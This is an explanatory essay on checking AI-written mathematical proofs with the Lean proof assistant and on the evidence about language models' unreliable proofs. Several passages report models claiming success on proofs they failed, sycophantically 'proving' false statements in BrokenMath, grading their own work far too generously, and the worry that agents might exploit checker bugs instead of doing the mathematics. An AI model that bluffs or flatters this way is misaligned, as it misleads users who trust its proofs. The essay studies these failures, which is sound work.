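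The unit distance conjecture did not allow such a short check. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when a given number of points is placed in a plane. The corners of a unit square, for example, give four such pairs. He conjectured that the largest number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. No single arrangement can refute a claim about growth, so the OpenAI model that disproved the conjecture in May 2026 had to supply an argument covering arrangements of more and more points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the argument, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the result as the first time a language model had resolved a "somewhat famous" problem.

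A specialist checks a proof line by line, fills in skipped steps, and tests intermediate claims on cases where they might fail. A good referee looks for anything that would make a statement false, unlike Joan, who searched her memory for anything that would make it true. The work is slow, and people miss things. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the end of three lectures in Cambridge. According to *黎曼猜想被证明之后* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, colleagues who then read the proof closely found a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor took until 1994 to repair. Nine readers are much safer than one, unless they all assume that someone else has checked the difficult part.

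The Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 also involved a proof assistant. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI released a version of the proof in Lean when it announced the result on 8 September (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). The dispute over who deserves credit does not affect whether the proof is correct.

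| Problem | Outcome | Announced | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (1946) | Disproved | May 2026 | Reading by nine mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture (1939) | Refuted in three or more dimensions | July 2026 | Direct calculation |
| Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth outside force | Blow-up proved | September 2026 | Proof assistant |
| Riemann hypothesis (1859) | Proved | November 2026 | Proof assistant, with several independent checkers |

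### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, while he was at Microsoft. A person or a language model writes a proof as Lean code. Much of this code usually consists of tactics, which are small programs that search for the next few steps. Lean expands the code into a complete proof, including every routine step, and passes it to the kernel, which checks each step against the rules of Lean's logic.

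Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, is the only part that has to be correct. A faulty tactic may waste time and a language model may write nonsense, but neither can turn a false statement into a theorem unless the kernel accepts the proof. If someone tries to prove in Lean that 1 does not equal 1, the search ends in an error message.

Most proofs build on earlier results. Mathlib, the main library, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors. According to Hales, anyone who needs a standard inequality can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it again. The definitions matter even more for checking, because software can't help much with them. The kernel can recheck every theorem in Mathlib, but it can't establish that Mathlib's definition of "prime number" matches what mathematicians mean by the term. Human experts have to read the definition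 and agree that it does.

Until recently, this kind of check took so much work that hardly anybody could do it. The formal version of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026 language models became good at translating ordinary proofs into formal ones, a task known as autoformalization. Anthropic announced in September that its models had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines. The theorem had been proved decades earlier, but the speed meant that mathematicians could begin to expect new results to come with formal proofs.

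### Buzzard's four questions

"Lean accepted it" can still be misleading. On 12 November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published a guide to such claims, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He disagreed both with people who think that any result with Lean code must be correct and with people who think that bugs and cheating AI make the code worthless. He proposed four questions instead:

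1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

In the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious proofs, meaning code written to trick the user.

Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that appears to state this, but it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean only requires a statement to make sense, as even "two plus two is five" does.

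This mistake is harmless, since no valid proof of a false statement exists. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous. Suppose the writer had accidentally limited n to numbers that are at least 3 and also at most 2. There are no such numbers, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of something named "Fermat's Last Theorem". The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* has a similar warning about complicated statements that somebody has labelled "TheRiemannHypothesis" but that don't express the Riemann hypothesis.

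An expert can spot the missing condition in Buzzard's example at a glance, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in its statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. Presumably, if the code defined one group on the list wrongly, the real group would be missing and the theorem would be false. That is a fair inference, but the proof could still succeed if a definition were so loose that it also let in groups that don't belong.

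A mismatch between a paper and its Lean code can also be open. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did.

Compiling a formal proof can take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where it couldn't delete his files, and the computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. The code also needs a compatible version of Lean, since a new release can break old code.

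Lean code can compile even if a proof is incomplete or relies on a false assumption. The command "sorry" lets a writer skip a proof and come back to it later. A writer can also declare a new axiom, an assumption that needs no proof, even if it is false. Another command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and a skipped proof appears in the list. According to the Lean Language Reference, a sound proof should depend on at most three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another allows a proof to pick a member from any collection that isn't empty. The third lets related objects count as the same, as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.

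A more devious writer could redefine a familiar symbol so that the theorem looks right but means something else. To guard against this, someone other than the prover writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data and checks that its statement matches the one in the trusted file. After that, the main thing left to doubt is the kernel, and the usual precaution is to run the exported proof through kernels written by other programmers.

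One small audit suggests that mistakes tend to be in the English descriptions of proofs rather than in the proofs themselves. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website written by instances of a language model used Buzzard's questions to audit its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, though two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. That count is rough because AI agents did the reading, but the kernels could not have found such mistakes, since they check only the formal proofs.

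### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, and it received all these checks in about a day. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that all these other points have a real part of exactly 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, if he was right, this sets the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes below any given size can be from the number mathematicians predict.

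Alpöge's proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which answers Buzzard's questions in order.

Alpöge took the formal statement from Mathlib instead of writing his own. It is short: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no proper value there.) Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the statement, which matters because Buzzard's Fermat example gives us reason to be suspicious of short statements that look right. It was also public long before the proof, so nobody can have adjusted it to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports on the project that produced it.

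Compiling the code took most of a day. Andrew Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules, the separate files that make up the proof, compiled without an error. By the next day dozens of other people had also compiled it, and all of them got an identical export of the proof. Sutherland, who works at MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude had also helped to find the proof, which would be a concern if his were the only run, but the other people's results remove most of that concern.

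To check that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not a lookalike, members of the community wrote a file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a feature of a newer checker called con-leche, confirmed that the statement in that file matched what Alpöge had proved. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a doctored library that defines "zeta function" differently. The main theorem and four others that Alpöge proved alongside it, including the same result for a larger family of functions, depend only on the three standard axioms.

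Lean's official kernel accepted the proof itself, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. These programs worked from the exported data, which can't run any commands, so malicious code hidden in Alpöge's files could not have interfered. Sutherland's log also records that five modules exceeded one checker's default step limit and passed when he raised it. Older copies of two checkers couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one type of definition it uses, but a newer version of con-leche accepted it.

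The joint statement expresses "full confidence" in the proof, and the evidence justifies this. The case also illustrates how much easier it is to check a proof than to find one. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months on a problem that had been open for 167 years, while con-leche checked the exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Anyone with a computer that has about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the check, and the result will be the same whether they think chatbots are a con or work for Anthropic.

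### When the checker is wrong

All this assumes that the checkers work, but in July 2026 two of them failed on the same proof. According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a disproof that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean and nanoda, the most widely used independent checker, both accepted it, but it was invalid because it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel.

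Lawrence Paulson, the computer scientist who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, draws a gloomy lesson from this in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares storing complete proofs so that a second program can recheck them to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and then finding that the spare doesn't start either. He adds that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had bugs of this kind too.

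*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) gives a more reassuring account of the same event. The two programs had different bugs. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old. Lean's developers produced a fix one hour after somebody reported the bug. De Moura concludes that a second checker still helps, because a false proof now needs two separate flaws to pass, but that people must keep both programs up to date.

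Both of them have a point. Suppose a false proof has one chance in a thousand of getting past each of two checkers. If the checkers fail independently, it has one chance in a million of getting past both. But checkers often aren't independent. A third one, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its programmer had copied that part of the design. The calculation is also wrong if the false proof comes from a person or program searching for flaws in both checkers at once. Language models have become very good at finding flaws. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that developers found a burst of bugs in Lean's checkers in 2026, and that some people feared AI agents would exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not yet seen an agent do this without being asked to.

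Breitner responded by having Claude write con-leche, a checker with its own correctness proof, under his close supervision. The correctness proof establishes that con-leche will never accept a proof of a false statement, provided that ordinary set theory is free of contradictions. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this eliminates programming mistakes in the checker but not in the software that turns the checker's code into a running program. So Breitner also had an AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and used a separate tool to prove that the translation follows the same method. A fault in the software that one version relies on is very unlikely to exist in the software that the other relies on. Both versions were ready before Alpöge's announcement, and both accepted the Riemann proof.

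This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel, which people had begun to doubt, checked the proof that con-leche is correct. Claude also helped with both the Riemann proof and the checker. These are reasonable grounds for wanting other checkers, but they are far from a reason to think the Riemann proof is wrong. For it to be wrong, con-leche would need a real flaw that the official kernel missed and that the Riemann proof relies on. The checkers other people wrote would also need flaws that made them accept a wrong proof. It is far more likely that the proof is correct.

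One might also doubt the logic that all these programs implement. Logicians already knew that Lean's rules are free of contradictions exactly when standard set theory, extended with some assumptions about very large infinite sets, is too. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves a closer connection: a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in that extended set theory. The Riemann hypothesis has an equivalent form of this kind. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore undermine a great deal of mathematics that has nothing to do with computers.

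The remaining risk is that people choose the wrong statement, download the wrong file or report the result dishonestly. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short and long established, and dozens of people repeated the check, so the chance that it was faulty seems well below the sister's 0.001. That figure would be too optimistic for a new theorem that rests on thousands of lines of unread definitions and whose proof has compiled only on one company's computers.

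### What a check doesn't supply

A successful check doesn't explain why a theorem is true. When the Jacobian counterexample appeared, there was no obvious reason for so many coefficients to cancel. Other mathematicians explained the counterexample within days. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) describes how the map sweeps along the tangent lines of a curve, a picture that leads to further counterexamples in every higher dimension. Knowing that the original map worked would not have been enough to find them.

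This job has barely begun for the Riemann hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, collects early reactions from people who know the field. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and Aaronson expects that it will take years to extract the ideas. According to Huxiu, a mathematician named Rubinstein produced a 164-page explanation within two days with the help of AI. It traces the main line of the argument through the estimates on which everything depends, but it can be only a start on a proof of 17 million lines.

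On the day that Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced another, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and had meant to polish for about another year. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had pointed out problems, and by late November nobody had established whether the argument holds. Specialists can follow Masullo's draft and argue with it, though it may be wrong, while nobody yet understands Alpöge's proof, which is correct. Mathematicians want a proof they can both understand and be certain of, and they usually get one, but a proof assistant can only establish that the proof is correct.

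A check also doesn't record who contributed what. The kernel would give the same result whether a mathematician had dictated every idea in a proof or a model had found the whole thing from one prompt after a thousand failures. Readers have to rely on what people disclose. Gao, for instance, states that the main idea and framework of his paper were his own, and that Claude helped with the proofs and the writing. This is probably true, but checking every formula in the paper would not confirm it.

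## Convincing mathematics that turns out wrong

Most of the mathematics that chatbots write is never checked with a proof assistant. Instead, a reader decides whether to believe it. It may be only plausible output, which is text with the marks of a good proof, such as technical vocabulary, orderly steps and a confident tone, whether or not the proof is correct. A model trained on a vast amount of mathematical writing can easily reproduce those marks. A reader who can't check the steps has little else to judge by, and is in much the same position as Joan at the tarot table.

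### One bad step

Suppose Joan asks a chatbot to prove that if two numbers a and b satisfy a² − 4a = b² − 4b, then a + b = 4. She tries 1 and 3 first, and both sides come to −3. With 0 and 4 both sides are 0, and with 5 and −1 both are 5. Each pair adds up to 4, so the claim looks right. The chatbot then gives her this proof:

1. Rearrange the equation: a² − b² = 4a − 4b.
2. Factor both sides: (a − b)(a + b) = 4(a − b).
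3. Divide both sides by a − b: a + b = 4.

The claim is false. If a and b are both 1, the two sides of the original equation are equal, but a + b is 2. The proof fails at step 3, which divides by a − b, because a − b is then zero. The proof shows only that a + b = 4 or a = b. Step 3 looks like a valid division, and Joan's tests missed the problem because she naturally picked two different numbers each time. Lean would have rejected the step, since Mathlib's rule for cancelling a factor requires a proof that the factor isn't zero.

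Anyone who remembers school algebra can find this mistake, but in research mathematics the bad step may be a statement that only a few specialists would recognise as false. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes an audit of eight proofs by language models, all of which depended on at least one assumption that the model hadn't justified. One proof treated two ways of assigning probabilities to random fields as equivalent and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". They are not equivalent, though the rest of the proof followed correctly from the claim that they are. Software designed to find such assumptions missed one in another proof, where the model had made the assumption without any phrase of that kind.

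### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the country's best high-school mathematicians, who write full proofs for six problems. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave the problems to language models within hours of their release in March 2025, too soon for the solutions to have entered any model's training data. Each model tried every problem four times. Four judges with experience of national Olympiad teams or team selection marked the proofs out of seven, with two judges for each problem. In the first round, the judges didn't know which model had written which proof.

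None of the six models in that round scored above 5 per cent. The final version of the paper covers eleven models, four of which passed 5 per cent. The best, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 30 per cent. The other seven models produced one perfect solution in 168 attempts. Leading models were already matching top students in contests that asked only for a number, so the low scores surprised people who had taken the contest results as evidence that models could do mathematics in general.

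Students who can't solve a problem usually know it, but the models almost always claimed success. The judges noted only two clear exceptions, both attempts by OpenAI's o3 at the second problem. Most of the mistakes were in the logic rather than the arithmetic. A model would prove something for one case and then use it for every case, or notice a pattern in small numbers and assume it continued. OpenAI's o3-mini often called a crucial step "trivial" and skipped it. In all four of its attempts at the sixth problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the judges couldn't find anywhere.

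The fifth problem asks for all the whole numbers with a certain property. A model called QwQ correctly worked out that every even number has it, but then put only the number 2 in a box as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues think this happened because training had rewarded models for ending with one boxed answer that a program could mark.

The models also graded proofs poorly. Petrov and colleagues gave three of them the marking scheme and a correct solution to each problem, then asked them to grade the attempts. The experts gave o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 points out of 42, but o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5.

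People also mistook invalid proofs for valid ones. *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* (Davis and Marcus, 2025) describes an AI researcher who accused the team of faking its results and posted a proof by o3 as evidence. That proof was also invalid. The researcher was rather like a psychic's satisfied client, convinced by something that read well. Davis and Marcus argued that the important task was to get models to say "I give up" when they couldn't solve a problem, rather than to get them to solve more Olympiad problems.

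Models also failed on some much easier material. *Proof or Bluff* (van Doorn, 2025), a discussion on the Lean forum, includes reports from mathematicians who asked models to prove a standard textbook theorem about metric spaces. Gemini 2.5 based its proof on a second theorem and, when asked to prove that one, relied on the first. About two weeks later, a forum member reported that OpenAI's newer o4-mini had proved the theorem properly.

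The Olympiad scores were also soon out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study from the same research group, reports that the best model released before the 2025 contest scored just under 5 per cent on it, while GPT-5.5 scored 98 per cent on the 2026 contest. Human reviewers checked all the marks. Some models had also become much better graders. GPT-5.4's marks were almost identical to the final ones, although Claude Opus 4.6 still gave its own solutions 59 per cent when the reviewers gave them 47. Davis and Marcus were right about the models of early 2025, but those scores are now far too low to cite as a limit on what language models can do. Research problems remain harder. Howlett reports that the best model in First Proof's second round failed on three or four of the ten.

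### Proofs of false statements

Olympiads only ask contestants to prove true statements, so their problems can't show whether a model would also "prove" a false one. Doing so would be a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, built a test for this from more than 600 problems set in 2025 competitions. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini turn each problem into a request to prove something false but believable. For example, one original problem was to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon with six given corners, and the altered version was to prove that the difference is 40, which is false. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad reviewed the altered problems and removed the weak ones, leaving 504.

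GPT-5-mini also sorted the responses according to whether they tried to prove the false statement or noticed the problem, using a majority vote of three runs. It agreed with human judges on 95 per cent of a sample of 250. GPT-5 did best of the ten models tested but still produced a proof of the false statement 29 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Most models were more easily misled by problems they couldn't solve. GPT-5 accepted the false version of a proof problem 21.5 per cent of the time when it could prove the true version, and 47.7 per cent of the time when it couldn't. This is bad for users, who are most likely to need help with the problems a model can't solve. Telling a model to check the statement before proving it helped a great deal in some cases, and cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34 percentage points, but nothing Petrov and colleagues tried eliminated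 the false proofs.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how much evidence an unchecked proof provides. Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and a model always offers a proof when it is true. GPT-5 would also offer one 29 per cent of the time when it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.29, or about 3.4. A proof from GPT-5 would then raise the chance that the statement is true from 50 to 78 per cent. With DeepSeek-V3.1 the ratio is only 1.4, and the chance rises to 59 per cent. A model that offered a proof of any statement it was given would have a ratio of 1, so its offer would be no evidence that the statement was true. By this measure DeepSeek-V3.1 was close to a psychic, and GPT-5 was better but still far from reliable.

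The false proofs were specific, unlike a cold reader's statements. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes a problem about minimum spanning trees, which connect every point in a network using links with the smallest total length. Half of the theorem that models had to prove was false. An expert gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's proof no marks, partly because it contained "made up facts" about networks. GPT-5 Pro's answer identified the statement as false, but then offered a proof of another false statement.

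*Beyond Benchmarks* has newer figures, from May 2026, for 87 false statements based on recent research papers. A high score means a model mostly refused to prove them. A model gets half credit for quietly proving a corrected version, so the scores don't give an exact rate of false proofs.

| Model | 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad | Handling false research statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 72% |
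| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect Olympiad proofs and still did badly on the false statements, so skill at proving true statements does not guarantee that a model will reject false ones. GPT-5.5 scored only three points higher than GPT-5.4 on the Olympiad, but 34 points higher on the false statements. That suggests developers can fix much of this problem, and the models released since May may well do better. Even so, a mathematician who used GPT-5.5 could not safely assume a theorem was true because the model had written a proof of it.

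### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, and mathematicians began looking for mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code.

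*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs by 10 October, and adds that such repairs are normal in research mathematics. With the three withdrawn papers, that makes 17 known faults, or about one for every 42 papers. The true rate must be higher, because people had been reading the papers for only four days, but it is unlikely to be close to the rates of false proofs in BrokenMath. As of 12 November, no more papers had been withdrawn.

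An error in one paper can invalidate others that rely on it. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new papers in the release, which nobody had confirmed at the time, so a reader could check all 62 pages and still not know whether the result was true.

Sources differ on how many of the papers have Lean code. Buzzard writes in the Xena Project guide that around 45 per cent of the 722 papers came with some, or about 325. He also mentions 290 theorems with Lean code. He doesn't explain the difference, but several papers may share a theorem, since there are nearly two papers for each problem. Leech and colleagues put the share at 42 per cent, counting only complete Lean proofs. On any of these counts, most of the papers had no formal proof.

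About 38 of the papers have Lean code that doesn't state the main theorem. One of them claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from section 5. Buzzard calls the corollary "already an impressive achievement". He doesn't accuse OpenAI of deception, and thinks it published before all the formal proofs were finished. But a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper may well assume that Lean has checked the main result. The code then makes the main proof look sound without verifying it, as the technical vocabulary does.

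A public website called Left to Solve invites people to set AI agents to work on 45,232 open problems. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) objects that the media repeated the site's count of 2,616 solved problems, although thousands of the proofs its software had accepted still needed review, and reviewers had already found that many addressed the wrong question. Richard DeMillo, who writes Number 10, considers this evidence for "the industrialization of noise". His post shows why accepted proofs can't simply be counted as solved problems, but he gives no figure for "many", so we can't work out from it how often the site is wrong.

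### Amateur proofs of the Riemann hypothesis

Even a supposed formal proof can be merely plausible output. *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Logan, 2025), posted to the Lean forum in April 2025, presented a proof that supposedly compiled in full and left nothing out. The mathematician David Loeffler replied within four hours that the last part of the code stated a claim without proving it. It was also the wrong claim. It said that certain numbers on the critical line, where the real part is 1/2, are zeros of the zeta function, whereas the Riemann hypothesis says that all zeros lie on that line except the known ones at negative even numbers. The code also assumed the hard parts as axioms, and it could not have compiled, because its thirtieth line made no sense in any version of Mathlib.

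Logan accepted the criticisms, denied any intention to mislead and posted new versions. One version contained a theorem named as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but its statement was just "True". Lean accepts such a theorem whatever its name, because "True" is trivial to prove.

A few weeks later, González (2025) announced in *MENTA v6* a formal proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to another statement. Readers found that the code defined the zeta function as 0 for every input. One remarked that this should make the hypothesis very easy to disprove, since every number would then be a zero. González promised a corrected version, but the project's settings were wrong, so the command meant to check it did essentially nothing. Another forum member compared the project to a theorem called "riemann_hypothesis" that states 1 + 1 = 2.

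Forum members suspected that language models had written much of this material. González replied that AI had only helped with the English. Both projects looked like formal proofs, with technical names, separate modules and assurances that everything compiled, but neither compiled as a whole. This seems to have been typical, since Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, observed that proofs by cranks and by AI often failed to compile. Buzzard doubted that better guidance would help, because cranks would ignore it and were "just going to believe the LLM", which developers had trained to be sycophantic. If he is right, these users were in a worse position than Joan, who paid for only one reading.

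Professionals also published code that compiled without proving anything. A list of past incidents in Rute's discussion includes some proofs in DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its Prover V2 model. An old version of Lean had a bug that could skip a proof without warning when an automatic search failed, and those proofs relied on it. Listing the axioms behind the theorems would have revealed the gap, but Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed that test.

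### Wrong proofs and wrong readings

These failures strongly support Bjarnason's warning about impressions. Wrong proofs convinced an AI researcher and several of the models that graded them, and readers could not tell from the style of OpenAI's withdrawn papers that there was a sign error. A critic could reasonably add that most users will never consult an expert, so it makes little practical difference to them that an expert could have found the mistake.

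A wrong proof has a mistake that somebody can find. Loeffler could point to the line where Logan's code broke, and OpenAI to the sign error that invalidated its paper. Nobody could do the same for "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", because the sentence is true of nearly everyone. In mathematics, experts can check the same text that impresses readers. Carlson had no way to mark astrologers' ordinary descriptions right or wrong, so he had to set them a matching task to count their errors.

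Researchers can count these errors, so developers can work on reducing them, as the scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 suggest. But the proofs need a lot of checking. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result in OpenAI's release took about three hours of ordinary computing time on average, while a specialist may need weeks to referee one long paper. Unless a proof comes with complete Lean code and someone has carefully read the formal theorem statement, readers outside the field will often have to wait for that specialist or trust the prose.

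## Known answers, human help and repeated attempts

If Joan's tarot reader really did name her uncle Jim and his heart attack, the reader might have found Jim's obituary that morning, watched Joan's face while reciting initials, or tried thirty names, of which Joan remembered one. A correct proof from a language model raises similar doubts, and checking it in Lean can't settle them. The training data may have contained the proof, a mathematician may have supplied the ideas, or the developers may have published one success without disclosing thousands of failures.

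### Answers that already existed

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is the counterpart of hot reading, but it can happen without dishonesty. For example, students may post solutions to contest problems on forums, and a developer may later include those forums in the training data. The model may then get an old problem right only because that text made the right answer probable. Developers can also inflate a score without training on the test, by trying many versions of a model on it and releasing the one that scores best.

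A model can also find existing answers through a web search. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists the problems Erdős left behind and marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, agreed that the solutions came from the literature.

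A hot reader hides the obituary, but GPT-5 pointed to the papers. People at OpenAI presented the solutions as discoveries. Finding forgotten papers is useful and let Bloom update his list, but it is evidence of skill at searching rather than solving. A proof assistant would not have caught the mistake, because the solutions were not in doubt.

### Fresh contests and private questions

The simplest control is to test a model on questions that didn't exist when its developers trained it. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) did this with mathematics contests, usually running the models within hours or days of each contest. To measure how much contamination had inflated scores on older contests, it also compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American contests, AIME and HMMT, using human contestants' results to allow for differences in difficulty. On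 the 2024 AIME problems, many models scored 10 to 20 per cent better than expected, and one scored about 40 per cent better. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to be in the training data.

Even new contests contained problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found such matches for eight of the 30 AIME problems from 2025, mostly the easier ones. Some of the best scores also came from models released after the contests. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 88 per cent on that February's HMMT, where the top 1 per cent of contestants scored 67. But contamination can't explain the earlier part of the rise. Models released before September 2024 scored below 10 per cent on the same problems, while OpenAI's o1, which was also available before the contest, did much better.

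A new problem may still need only a familiar method. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this revealed little about new abilities. On a difficulty scale devised by a coach of the American team, the five solved problems rated 25 or less, and models had already solved a problem rated 30. The sixth rated 50, and no model solved it. The models had at least become more reliable, since each had only one submission and made no logical errors in the five proofs.

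Another control is to keep the questions secret. FrontierMath, which the research group Epoch AI launched in November 2024, consists of hard, unpublished problems whose answers a program can check. The models of the time solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions, which many of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, and apologised for not being more open about the arrangement. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but secrecy is a weak control when the company under test can see the answers. Balunovic and colleagues also object that outsiders can't verify results on a private test.

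In July 2025 Epoch added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Someone who distrusts OpenAI might discount part of that rise, but it would be better to test models on questions whose answers no AI company has ever held.

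### First Proof

Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford and ten other mathematicians designed such a test in *First Proof* (2026). Each problem came from the research of a mathematician who had solved it but not yet posted the solution online. Most were lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a larger one. The organisers published ten problems with encrypted solutions in February 2026 and released the key a week later. In the meantime, nobody could copy the solutions, and the organisers couldn't change them unnoticed.

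Public chatbots had solved two of the ten problems in the organisers' own trials. According to Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026), OpenAI then claimed six solutions, of which five held up, and Google solved six. The companies used unreleased systems and had mathematicians on staff, and outsiders couldn't tell how much the mathematicians had helped.

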